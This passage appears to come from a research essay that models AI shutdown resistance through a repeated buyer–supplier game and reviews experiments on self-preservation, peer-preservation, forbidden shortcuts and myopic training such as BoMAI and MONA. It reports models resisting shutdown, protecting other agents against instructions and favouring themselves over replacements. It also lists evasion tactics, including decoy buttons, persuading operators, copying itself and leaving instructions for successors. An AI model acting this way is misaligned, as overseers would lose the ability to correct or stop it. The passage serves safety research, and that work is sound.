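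Turner and colleagues also prove that an action that strictly increases power at γ = 1 still does so when γ is close enough to 1. They leave open how far the result about optimal behaviour carries over to agents with γ close to 1. They conjecture that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends this result from optimal agents to many other ways of making decisions, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that impatient agents might still tend to collect short-term power. Impatience may therefore change the kind of power an agent seeks without removing the tendency to seek it.

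### A model that joins both effects

The buyer and supplier with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 illustrate this. They have been cooperating, and the buyer cares only about its own points. After one round, only the buyer learns that its operator will certainly shut it down before the next. The buyer earns no points after a shutdown, and if it prevents this one, it won't face another.

A shutdown would cause the buyer to lose later rounds worth 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3δ/(1 − δ) points, so it would give up at most that many points to avert the shutdown. If the two sides had been defecting, each later round would be worth 1 point instead of 3, and the buyer would give up at most δ/(1 − δ) points.

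| δ | Highest price for survival under cooperation | Highest price under mutual defection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Cooperation fails | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 9 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 27 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 297 | 99 |

Patience raises the buyer's stake in survival in two ways. It gives more weight to each later round, and once δ reaches 1/2 it also makes cooperation possible. Cooperation triples the value of each of those rounds to the buyer. At the same level of patience, a buyer therefore has more reason to resist shutdown if it and its supplier cooperate than if they don't.

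Now suppose that resisting costs *c* points, counting effort, risk and any penalty. The buyer cooperates without resisting if δ is at least 1/2 and 3δ/(1 − δ) is less than *c*, or in other words if

1/2 ≤ δ < *c*/(*c* + 3).

This range is empty unless resistance costs more than 3 points. It runs from 0.5 to 0.8 at a cost of 12, and from 0.5 to 0.9 at a cost of 27. People cooperated reliably only when cooperation also passed the risk-dominance test, which requires a δ of 0.6 here. For an agent to meet that standard without resisting, resistance has to cost more than 4.5 points. Because the range widens as the cost of resistance rises, overseers could widen it with better security instead of making the agent less patient.

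Resistance often reduces the chance of shutdown without eliminating it. If it lowers that chance from 50 to 30 per cent, it is worth a fifth of the full stake, or 5.4 points at δ = 0.9. An agent that would give up 27 points for certain survival may therefore leave a well-guarded switch alone.

An agent's stake in avoiding shutdown also depends on the risk of shutdown in later rounds. Suppose the buyer has a patience of 0.99. Avoiding shutdown now is worth 297 points if there is no further risk, but only about 50 if the operator maintains a 5 per cent chance of shutdown after every later round. The earlier calculation showed that a 5 per cent risk leaves plenty of room for cooperation, so a continuing risk weakens the motive to avoid a single shutdown much more than it weakens cooperation. However, an agent that could permanently disable the switch would still gain the full 297 points.

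Suppliers can also reduce the buyer's stake in survival. If they respond to a buyer that resists shutdown by defecting against it forever, survival at δ = 0.9 is worth 9 points instead of 27. If they refuse to deal with it, survival is worth nothing. The shadow of the future then discourages resistance, but only if the suppliers find out about it and would rather punish the buyer than keep making money with it. The threat of punishment also does little to restrain an agent that can reach its goals without the suppliers.

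### Goals that outlast the agent

In the joint model, the buyer cares about points it will collect itself. An agent can also care about a future it won't be part of. Suppose a factory's owner asks a language model, in a single conversation, to arrange a supply of parts for the coming year. The model has no memory of earlier conversations, and nobody will recognise it afterwards. If it adopts the owner's aim as its goal, it has a reason to keep the conversation going until the supply contract is signed.

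If the contract brings 3 points in every later round, it is worth 27 at δ = 0.9. The goal would lose those 27 points if the agent were shut down just before the signing, but a shutdown just after would cause no loss. The agent's motive to resist shutdown comes from its horizon, so it would remain even if the agent's memory or name were removed. Suppliers can't punish this agent after the conversation ends, but they can punish the factory. That prospect would influence the agent if it cares about the factory's later supplies and knows the suppliers can tell whose agent it is.

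The reverse case is a buyer with a year's ledger and a goal that ends tonight. Nothing that happens tomorrow affects its goal, but the rest of today still does. If it has five orders left at 3 points each, it would lose about 11 points by being shut down, at δ = 0.9. When an agent's goals end with the episode, its reason to resist shutdown is limited to what it can still gain in that episode.

### From resistance to catastrophe

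Some people object to warnings about AI on the grounds that we could simply switch off a dangerous system. Others often cite theorems about shutdown in reply, but Thorstad argues that the theorems don't support this reply without further assumptions.

Resisting shutdown doesn't necessarily mean doing harm. Turner and colleagues' results don't imply that agents will want to disempower humanity, though they might explain why an agent that already wanted to would resist shutdown. Power in their sense is only the ability to achieve one's goals, so an agent trying to save the whales would seek it too. Even an agent that seeks power may stop far short of taking control from humanity, just as most people want money but very few rob banks.

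Thorstad also objects to counting goals. Suppose the designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. Once the agent enters, it can never leave. In the corridor example, they could offer ninety idle rooms instead of one shutdown state. By the same count, a very patient agent would enter Dreamland for 90 goals out of 99. If this works, designers can easily remove the danger. If it fails because the agent regards all ninety rooms as much the same as being off, then the number of states never reliably predicted what it would do.

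A related complaint is that shuffled goals need not be likely. Thorstad would help an old lady across the street and wouldn't rob her. Because there are many other ways to harm her, most shuffled versions of his values would favour one of them, but this doesn't make him lucky to have the values he has. Turner and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that some versions may be likelier than others and that designers try to specify good rewards.

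Thorstad (2026) turns to Thornley's First Theorem in a second paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. He gives the example of his dog, which prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it alone, but drops it when told to. An artificial agent might likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The request gives it evidence that carrying on may do serious harm. If it cares about people's wishes, the request also gives it a new reason to comply.

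The joint model can represent both points. Suppose a request convinces the buyer that each further round has a 10 per cent chance of losing it 30 points instead of earning it 3. It then expects to lose 0.3 points a round, so it prefers to shut down, and greater patience strengthens this preference. A dislike of disobeying has the same effect as a larger penalty for resisting. At δ = 0.9, this dislike alone would have to be worth more than 27 points to keep the buyer from resisting a shutdown that is otherwise certain.

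Thornley doubts that developers could rely on such a dislike. They might train an agent not to block the shutdown button, but it could still hide its behaviour, make threats, build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one. Developers might remove each habit they test for without giving the agent a general aversion to resisting shutdown, and a large enough opportunity could outweigh even a general aversion. Thorstad replies that developers need this aversion only if the agent is otherwise inclined to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which doesn't always obey him but won't eat him.

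The arguments against counting weaken Turner and colleagues' results and a later theorem by Krakovna and Kramar, which also requires a discount factor close to 1. They don't affect Thornley's Third Theorem, which starts from one agent's preferences and doesn't rely on counting. The argument about requests changes the amounts in the Third Theorem, because an agent that cares about obeying has more to lose by resisting, but the link with patience remains as long as the agent still expects to achieve more by carrying on. Thorstad's criticism does rule out inferring directly that an agent would sacrifice humanity to stay on because it would give something up to stay on.

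How well good behaviour carries over to new situations matters to both sides. Thorstad expects that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake won't steal an albino one. Gunter and colleagues prove a more limited result. If every policy within a certain distance of the best one reaches shutdown in fewer than *N* steps on average, then in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within half that distance will do so in fewer than *N* + 1. The guarantee fails if the agent can "play dead" by entering a state that looks almost like shutdown but that the agent can later leave.

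Gunter and colleagues treat an agent's memory as part of its state, so a year of new entries in the ledger changes a persistent agent's situation, perhaps substantially. They also mention heavy discounting as one way a goal can encourage shutdown, which makes the first condition easier to meet with an impatient agent.

### Trade as a reason for peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that advanced AI systems would be more peaceful if they had a stake in future dealings. They consider systems that are at least as capable as people and have different goals from ours. Under present law, a company would own such a system and would have strong reason to switch it off or reprogram it. For example, a system that shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals is worth much less to the owner than a replacement that shares 80 per cent. The system would therefore have a strong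 reason to resist, and its resistance would give people more reason to act against it. They conclude that people and the system would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by trying to disable the other first.

Threatening the AI with legal penalties wouldn't help much, because it already expects its owner to turn it off. A right not to be shut down wouldn't solve the problem either. People couldn't credibly promise to respect that right as AIs grew more capable, and any benefit to the AI would be a loss for people.

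Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI might supply a cure for a deadly cancer in return for computing power to use as it likes. Each bargain leaves both sides better off, and a long series could be worth far more than either side could gain by attacking. No court could enforce a treaty in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other, since after a breach "there would be no one left in the aftermath to sue". Ordinary contracts are small enough to enforce, and they give both sides something to lose by attacking.

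This is the shadow of the future on a large scale, but patience supports peace only if trade brings more per round than victory would. Suppose an AI earns 3 points a round from trade and would immediately lose 8 points by attacking. If victory would leave it with 2 points a round, it never attacks, however patient it is. If victory would bring 4 points a round from then on, the extra point per round is worth 5 in total at a discount factor of δ = 0.8 and 10 at δ = 0.9. Only the more patient AI attacks, because only its gain exceeds the 8 points lost.

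The proposal therefore depends on people continuing to have something to sell that an AI couldn't get more easily by force. Salib and Goldstein think they will for longer than many expect. Even if AI systems become better than people at every valuable task, they may gain by leaving some work to people and using their own time where it is worth most. Salib and Goldstein also discuss several ways in which conflict could still occur if AI systems had these rights.

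A harder problem arises when people do want to shut a system down. For the system, a permanent shutdown is like a known last round, because nobody can reward it afterwards for complying or punish it for what it did in its final hours. If the buyer learns before its last order that it will certainly be shut down, it has no later trade to lose by cheating on that order, and it would sacrifice as many as 27 points to prevent the shutdown.

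An AI that expects to keep trading has a reason to behave well, because misbehaving could lose it future trade. Once it expects to be deleted, that future trade becomes a reason to resist, because resisting could preserve it. Salib and Goldstein remark that further penalties hardly deter a system that already expects to be turned off, and the same is true of the threat of losing trade. Their argument is about preventing war between parties that both expect to survive, and it gives no reason to think that a wealthy trading AI would accept being switched off.

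### Pauses and successors

A temporary shutdown differs from a last round because somebody can still reward or punish the agent when it returns. Suppose the operator stops the buyer and later lets it resume where it left off. At δ = 0.9, the buyer loses 2.7 points if it misses one round and about 24 if it misses twenty, compared with 27 if the shutdown is permanent.

The buyer also has a reason not to cheat in the last round before the pause, because the supplier can punish it as soon as it returns. At δ = 0.9, this threat deters cheating if the pause lasts at most 20 rounds. An operator that pauses its agents often but briefly can therefore keep most of the benefit of future dealings while giving the agents little reason to resist.

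All of this depends on the agent believing that it will resume. If it thinks there is only an even chance of a restart after one round, the pause lowers its expected payoff by nearly 15 points. An operator that sometimes describes permanent shutdowns as pauses would make its agents less willing to accept real pauses. Salib and Goldstein's doubts about whether people can make credible promises to AI systems apply here too, although an operator that has restarted an agent a hundred times can at least cite that record.

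A successor can reduce what an agent loses from even a permanent shutdown, if the agent's goal is for the work to continue, whoever does it. If the buyer wants the factory supplied and expects a successor to do this 90 per cent as well, it loses 2.7 points from a permanent shutdown instead of 27. The successor makes no difference if the buyer wants to collect the points itself.

*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes how an agent might make copies of itself, or other agents that serve its goals, and spread them out so that losing any one copy matters less. Each copy would usually still want to preserve itself, because it can be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. An agent that readily accepts the end of one process may be relying on its copies to pursue its goals.

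Operators often choose a successor because they want different behaviour. The buyer may then expect its replacement to pursue the buyer's goal badly or not at all, so it again stands to lose most of the original 27 points. An agent with goals of this kind has less reason to prevent its own retirement than to influence its successor, for example by recommending a model that shares its aims or by leaving instructions in files the successor will read.

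## Whether models resist shutdown, and what memory adds

Most shutdown experiments interrupt a language model partway through a task, when it has no lasting memory and nothing at stake beyond the rest of that task. Shutdown can still interfere with the model's goal. For example, a buying agent with five orders left today could not complete them if its operator shut it down now, even if its goal ends tonight. The results of these experiments show how much resistance to expect from an episodic agent before it is given lasting memory.

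### Stopping a model in the middle of a task

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran the best-known experiment on shutdown resistance. According to Thorstad, they asked 13 models to fetch and solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that fetching the next problem would run a script to shut the model down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

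Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent of runs. When told that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4 resisted in 67 per cent of runs. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, replied that the models faced two conflicting instructions and that it was unclear which one mattered more. In their version of the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted shutdown immediately in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs when the prompt didn't mention shutdown in advance, and in 84 per cent when the prompt told it to allow shutdown. When the prompt also said that shutdown took priority and explained how to accept it, Gemini, o3 and o4-mini complied every time. All three still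 complied when the prompt added that a newer model would replace them.

In their most informative test, Rajamanoharan and Nanda kept the original, unclear instructions but removed the conflict between the task and shutdown by sending the shutdown message after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied in every run, behaving like an agent with nothing left to gain from the episode. Some of the earlier resistance may also have come from the artificial setting. In a third of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply, it considered in its written reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

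Schlatter and colleagues largely agree about the cause in their paper, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*. The remaining disagreement is about how reassuring this is. On one view, a model that stays on to finish its task is doing what the theory of instrumental goals predicts. A clear instruction can outweigh that reasoning in one test, but developers can't write an instruction for every situation. The opposing view is that a prompt that supplies the goal can also limit it.

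The second view is plausible for an episodic agent. It is less comforting if training has given a model a goal that it has in every conversation, because the operator didn't write that goal and may not be able to override it. The maths test provides little evidence about such goals. Thorstad adds that continuing with the problems would have done no serious harm, so the test also can't show what these models would do if continuing were seriously harmful.

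### Interrupting ordinary programming work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) studied seven newer models in more ordinary conditions. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (real software problems to fix), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (recorded conversations between developers and coding agents). They cut each recording off at ten points, inserted one of six stop requests and recorded what the model did next, for a total of 63,000 tests. The model could ask for a signature check to find out whether a request came from its trusted operator.

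The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. These figures include refusing, asking for a delay and carrying on with the work. Biyani and colleagues had also run a smaller set of tests without the signature check. The table gives the percentage of responses that didn't comply.

| Model | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, without | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, without |
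|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 23.0 |

A model isn't necessarily wrong to ignore an unverified request to stop, since an attacker can hide a false one in a file. Biyani and colleagues planted 32 such false requests for each model. Gemini stopped for 26 of them, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none. A high rate in the "without" columns may therefore partly reflect reasonable distrust of unverified requests.

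But doubt about the sender can't explain all of the failures to comply. On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of them came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. When models gave a reason, it was often that the task came first or was nearly finished. Once, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then requested a delay because it had completed a fix but not yet submitted it. The stated reasons may not be the real ones, and models gave no reason for about half of the failures on SWE-bench.

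Clear, verifiable requests thus bring most, but not all, of these models close to full compliance during a task. Biyani and colleagues tested only how models responded to a request that had already arrived, so a model that talked its operator out of sending one would have passed. All the goals came from the prompt, so the results don't cover goals a model might have acquired in training.

### When only a forbidden route works

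The theory of instrumental goals predicts that an agent will break a rule more often when doing so helps it reach its goal. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested this with ten models and seven workplace tasks. Each task had an official route and a shortcut, which company policy usually forbade. In one task, the operator was about to retire the machine on which the agent was working. In another, a customer-support agent could leave unapproved notes for its future sessions.

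The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. The baseline rate, with the official route open, was 1.9 per cent. It rose to 17.6 per cent when Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues blocked that route. Saying that success was critical or describing the stakes in existential terms made no difference. Models used permitted shortcuts 7.6 percentage points more often when the shortcuts helped with the task than when they didn't.

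The models therefore responded more to whether a shortcut was useful than to dramatic language about what they might lose. Clearer rules helped, as in the maths test. In a follow-up on the three tasks with the most violations, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. A reminder to report the obstacle instead reduced this to 4 of 18.

The task with the unapproved notes is directly relevant to memory, because it gave an episodic agent a chance to make itself more persistent. Few models took that chance, and the task and three others together accounted for only 13 violations in 960 runs. However, the agent usually had an approved way to pass information to the next shift, so it had little need for a secret one.

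### Judging one's own replacement

A model can also favour its own survival when it gives advice. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether a company should replace its AI system with one that scored slightly better on tests. Each model answered twice with the same scores, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. Migliarini and colleagues counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system in the first role but replacing it in the second.

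Thirteen of the models did this in more than 40 per cent of 1,000 scenarios. The rate was 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 61.3 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 77.7 per cent for Grok 4 Fast. The opposite reversal was extremely rare, so careless answers can't explain the result. Allowing a model to reason for longer usually lowered the rate. Qwen3-8B's rate was 85.6 per cent without extended reasoning and 41.6 per cent with it.

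This is weaker evidence of self-preservation than the name suggests. A model that argues for whichever side the prompt assigns to it will score highly even if it has no stake in surviving. In the second role, the model isn't facing shutdown. The bias did shrink, even without memory, when the prompt described the successor as a continuation of the model. This fits Hao and Ho's finding that what a model objects to losing depends on what it takes itself to be.

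*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 experiments and rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards it but has serious weaknesses. The paper doesn't give a probability. Its rating rests on two studies of models available by mid-2025, so it doesn't cover the newer tests. Both studies used artificial crises that made the threat obvious, and Uuk and colleagues think the models may have been playing a role or following instructions.

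Unfinished tasks alone don't easily explain the results of one of those two studies, though, by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic. Most of the models tested still acted to avoid being replaced when they had no assigned goal and the new model had the same priorities. Some reasoned that their removal would hurt the company, some doubted that the new model really shared their priorities, and some just asserted that self-preservation mattered. Lynch and colleagues suspected a mixture of motives.

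### Remembering a colleague

In all of these tests, the model dealt with strangers. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, by Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026), gave models a history with another AI agent. The model had to assess that agent's work or manage the server that held that agent's files, and following instructions would lead to the other agent's shutdown. Peer-preservation means acting against such instructions to keep the other agent running.

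Potter and colleagues varied only what the model knew about its dealings with the other agent. A summary of their work together included a trust score, which was 9.5 out of 10 for a good colleague, 5.2 for a middling one and 2.1 for a bad one. In one version the model had to retrieve the summary from a memory store, and in others it found the summary in a company file.

All eight models sometimes protected the other agent, even when they recognised it as uncooperative. They did so more often for better colleagues, in up to 99 per cent of runs. This habit of repaying good treatment makes honesty worthwhile in the buyer's market, but here it works against the overseers, because the agent repays a colleague with protection that the agent has no authority to give.

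The models also resisted their own shutdown more when another agent was present. This is expected if having a peer gives an agent more to lose, just as having a cooperative supplier triples the buyer's stake in survival. But the comparison was only between having a peer and having none, so it doesn't show whether a longer relationship increases resistance. The other agent's presence may also have changed how the models understood the situation.

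An independent team repeated the main tests on five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship. In most scenarios, protection again rose with the quality of the relationship. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but Gemini 3 Flash's differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran Gemini with the same settings, so Google may have changed the model between runs. With only 50 runs per rate, chance alone can produce a gap of nearly 20 points. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size.

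The same team then replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad assessment. The four models they tested protected the human about as much as the AI. This result helps to choose between two explanations that Potter and colleagues offered, "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" or something like solidarity among AIs (Fortune, 2026). If solidarity were the cause, the models should have protected the human less. An aversion to harming others fits better, although it doesn't explain why the models protected good colleagues more than bad ones. Some Claude models openly refused to do the assessment on the grounds that the shutdown was unethical, which also obstructs the overseers, though they know it is happening.

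More reasoning had no consistent effect. It increased peer-preservation in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, so better models may not avoid the problem simply by reasoning more.

These experiments show that the content of a memory can change whether a model obeys an instruction about shutdown. But the experimenters wrote the memory, which described the conduct of a colleague the model had never worked with. Potter et al. didn't test whether a record of an agent's own work, such as a ledger it has kept for a year, makes it defend itself.

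### A model trained to defend its memories

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, July 2026) describes a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, that defended its continued operation, but only because researchers had trained it to. They fine-tuned it on answers that treated its continued operation as worth preserving, arguing that replacing it would waste accumulated context, working relationships, familiarity with its users and unfinished work.

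They then tested the model in 36 conversations about shutdown, replacement and similar events. Another model played the other side for up to eight turns, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for self-preservation. In one, the model ran a university help desk while accounts moved to a new system. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, not a sales pitch, but the model kept recommending that it stay available through the move, citing its accumulated knowledge of the problems. The judge scored this conversation 8, for clear advocacy without refusal or deception.

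The wording of the training answers affected how strongly the behaviour carried over to new situations. Scores were highest when the answers spelled out the model's own stake in continuing, and lower when de la Fuente and Conmy removed that stake but kept the practical case for continuity. This means a model can learn to argue for the service it provides without learning to argue as strongly for itself.

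The training examples were single exchanges, so the model had no accumulated context when it learned to say that its accumulated context was valuable. An agent that makes this argument is therefore giving poor evidence that memory motivates it. The argument may still be correct, since an operator who deletes a year's ledger does lose something. An agent that points this out once and then shuts down is being helpful.

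### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested one model on the same shutdown choice with and without its own lasting memory. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say their tasks leave out long-running memory, among other things. Biyani and colleagues provide the closest evidence because they compared stop requests at different points in a recording, and later requests come after a longer history.

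The results of that comparison were mixed. On SWE-bench, failures to comply rose from 0.3 per cent near the start to 1.2 per cent near the end, partly because more models said they had nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, they peaked at 4.5 per cent around the middle and fell to 1.9 per cent at the end. On SWE-chat, they stayed between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent throughout. A longer history therefore doesn't generally make models more likely to resist. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of memory, because all of this history came from a single session and the task was also in a different state when the request came later.

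In a proper test, experimenters could let the buyer fill orders over many separate sessions and write its own notes, then make identical copies of it. Each copy would receive the same verified stop request under slightly different conditions. The table lists the comparisons that would separate the effects of memory from those of other things that can last.

| What the experimenters change | What they keep the same | What a difference would suggest |
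|---|---|---|
| The buyer has its own notes, or neutral text of the same length | Goal, name and stop request | Memory affects resistance |
| The notes are its own, or equally useful notes from another buyer | Goal, name and stop request | The buyer values its own past, not just useful information |
| The goal ends with today's order, or covers the whole year | Notes, name and stop request | The horizon affects resistance |
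| The operator keeps the notes for a successor, or deletes them | Notes, name and goal | The buyer is protecting the records or the work |
| The buyer will resume tomorrow, or never | Notes, name and goal | The buyer values its own continued operation |

The stop request should arrive between orders. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda waited until the task was over, none of the models resisted, so any resistance from a buyer with a memory would stand out. The buyer's notes also need checking for unfinished tasks. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, points out that these agents keep standing commitments and task ledgers as well as memories. A note that promises a supplier an order on Friday is an unfinished task, and it could make the buyer resist just as an unsolved maths problem could.

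The experimenters would also have to describe the buyer to itself in the same words every time. In Migliarini's study, changing how the model understood its successor changed the bias, and *The Artificial Self*, an essay on identity in AI systems, argues more generally that self-models cause behaviour. The experimenters should also confirm that the buyer reads its notes. In the peer-preservation replication, the smallest model consulted its memory in only about 46 per cent of runs until the team added a reminder, which raised the figure to 99 per cent.

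The theory of the patient buyer predicts that memory strengthens a buyer's motive to resist permanent shutdown when its goal is long-term, because memory makes it better at its job. Suppose the buyer has a year-long goal with δ = 0.9, and earns 3 points a round with its notes and 2 without them. If we treat the year as endless for simplicity, a buyer that is shut down loses 27 points if it has the notes and 18 if it doesn't. It loses nothing if it only wants the work done and an equally good successor inherits the notes, or if its goal ended with the last order. If it still resisted in these cases, and resisted more with its own notes than with another buyer's, that would suggest an attachment to its memory that the theory doesn't predict.

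The models might behave differently if they detect that they are being tested. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The average estimate was 0.95 or higher for the two benchmarks but 0.79 for the recorded developer sessions, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use. An experiment on memory would therefore be better based on real work records than on an invented year of orders. It should also give the buyer some influence over whether the stop request is sent, since an agent that remembers its operator may be able to use that memory to persuade them not to send it.

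Such an experiment would need about 1,640 independent runs in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, if 1.4 per cent of responses fail to comply without memory and memory doubles that rate. Biyani and colleagues ran 3,000 tests of each model on each collection, but many of these shared a task and so weren't independent. A test with 50 runs per condition would most likely produce one case of resistance or none in each condition.

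## Training agents to care only about the current episode

An agent loses nothing by being shut down if everything it cares about has already happened. If the buyer's only goal is to fill today's orders well, it has no reason at closing time to argue for another day or copy itself to another server. Developers could therefore try to train myopic agents, which care only about the current episode. A myopic agent can still be very capable and keep a full record of earlier episodes.

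Myopia would also weaken an agent's motive to gather power. Collecting money, allies or spare copies of itself usually requires a sacrifice now for a benefit later. If the benefit comes after the episode, a myopic agent has no reason to make the sacrifice.

### Steps, episodes and discounting

An agent can be short-sighted in several ways, which differ in how much the agent would lose by being shut down. Suppose the buyer has just filled an order. It has five more orders today and others every day after that, each worth 3 points. The table shows how much weight different buyers give to later orders, and what each would lose if its operator permanently shut it down now.

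| What the buyer cares about | Weight of the next order | Weight of tomorrow's first order | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the current order | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only today's orders, with δ = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 11 |
| All orders, with δ = 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.004 | 2 |
| All orders, with δ = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 27 |

Heavy discounting reduces an agent's interest in the future but never removes it. The buyer with δ = 0.4 looks safer than one that cares about the whole day, since it loses only 2 points. But a prize of a million points ten rounds from now is worth about 105 points to it today, so it would give up 100 points to survive and collect the prize. A buyer that cares only about today would give up nothing for a prize that comes tomorrow. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, prefer a fixed cut-off for this reason. Rewards beyond the cut-off have no influence, while nearby rewards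 can keep their full weight.

### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed an agent that should eventually become indifferent to power over the outside world. They call it BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. An episode runs as follows:

1. An operator enters a room containing the computer, and the door locks. No information can leave the room while the door is closed.
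2. The agent prints text on a screen. The operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1, and they repeat this for a fixed number of steps.
3. The agent chooses its text to maximise its total reward for the current episode.
4. If the operator presses a button to leave early, the agent receives 0 for every remaining step, and the episode ends before the door opens.
5. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it.

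The agent can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then its rewards for the episode are fixed. Taking over a bank would therefore bring it no additional reward for that episode.

BoMAI remembers its past episodes and learns from all of them. It resembles the buyer with a year's ledger and a goal that ends tonight, except that it could only recommend a supplier and the operator would have to place the order.

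The agent assigns probabilities to many models of the world and plans each episode using the most probable one. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions, and this happens more often when the agent expects to learn a lot from it. Cohen and colleagues proved that the agent needs the mentor less and less, and eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The proof assumes that the possibilities the agent considers include the true world and the mentor's true way of acting.

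A harder problem is making the agent believe that outside power is useless to it. The agent might suspect that its reward is not the number the operator typed but the number stored in the computer's memory, which someone could change after the episode. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both theories fit the agent's experience equally well. An agent that believed its reward was the stored number might trick the operator into starting a process in the outside world that changes that number.

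The solution is to favour world models that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. For each extra unit of memory a model needs, the designers multiply its initial probability by a number β between 0 and 1. A model that tracks both the room and the outside world should need more memory than one that tracks only the room, and Cohen and colleagues assume that this holds for every sufficiently accurate model. Under that assumption, they prove that a small enough β makes it as likely as the designers want that the agent will, from some episode onwards, always plan with a model in which influencing the outside world earns it no reward.

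The theorem doesn't specify which episode that is. For earlier episodes, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument that the mentor can show the agent that opening the door ends its rewards, long before the agent knows enough about the world to make elaborate plans. Nobody could run the algorithm, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. Confining the agent to the room also rules out much of what companies want agents for, since an agent that browses the web or places orders affects the outside world during its episode.

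Inside the room, the agent still has a reason to keep its episode going. If ten steps remain and it expects a reward of 0.8 for each, it loses 8 points if the operator leaves now. To prevent that, it could flatter the operator or threaten to cause harm outside the room. Cohen and colleagues think such a threat would be weak, because the operator could defeat it by doing nothing after leaving. They are less confident that the agent's answers would be correct, since it benefits from convincing the operator whether or not it is right.

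In 2024, Cohen and co-authors proposed in *Science* that governments stop developers from building sufficiently capable agents that plan over the long term. They argued that safety tests are unreliable for such agents, which might behave well only during testing. Enforcing this rule would require a way to tell how far ahead an agent plans. The length of its training episodes would be a poor guide if the agent can develop goals that extend beyond those episodes.

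### Moving foresight to the overseer

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is a training method from Google DeepMind that tries to make an agent useful for work that requires planning, even though the agent cares only about its current step. It relies on an overseer to supply the foresight.

Its purpose is to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to all the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn a first step whose only use is to prepare a later cheat. A MONA agent learns instead to choose the action *a* in each state *s* that maximises

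*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*).

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Suppose the buyer can spend 2 points today to inspect a supplier's factory. With ordinary training, it learns to inspect if inspections lead to higher earnings later. With MONA, it learns to inspect if the overseer judges that an inspection is worth more than 2 points. The overseer must judge this from the plan, without seeing how it turns out.

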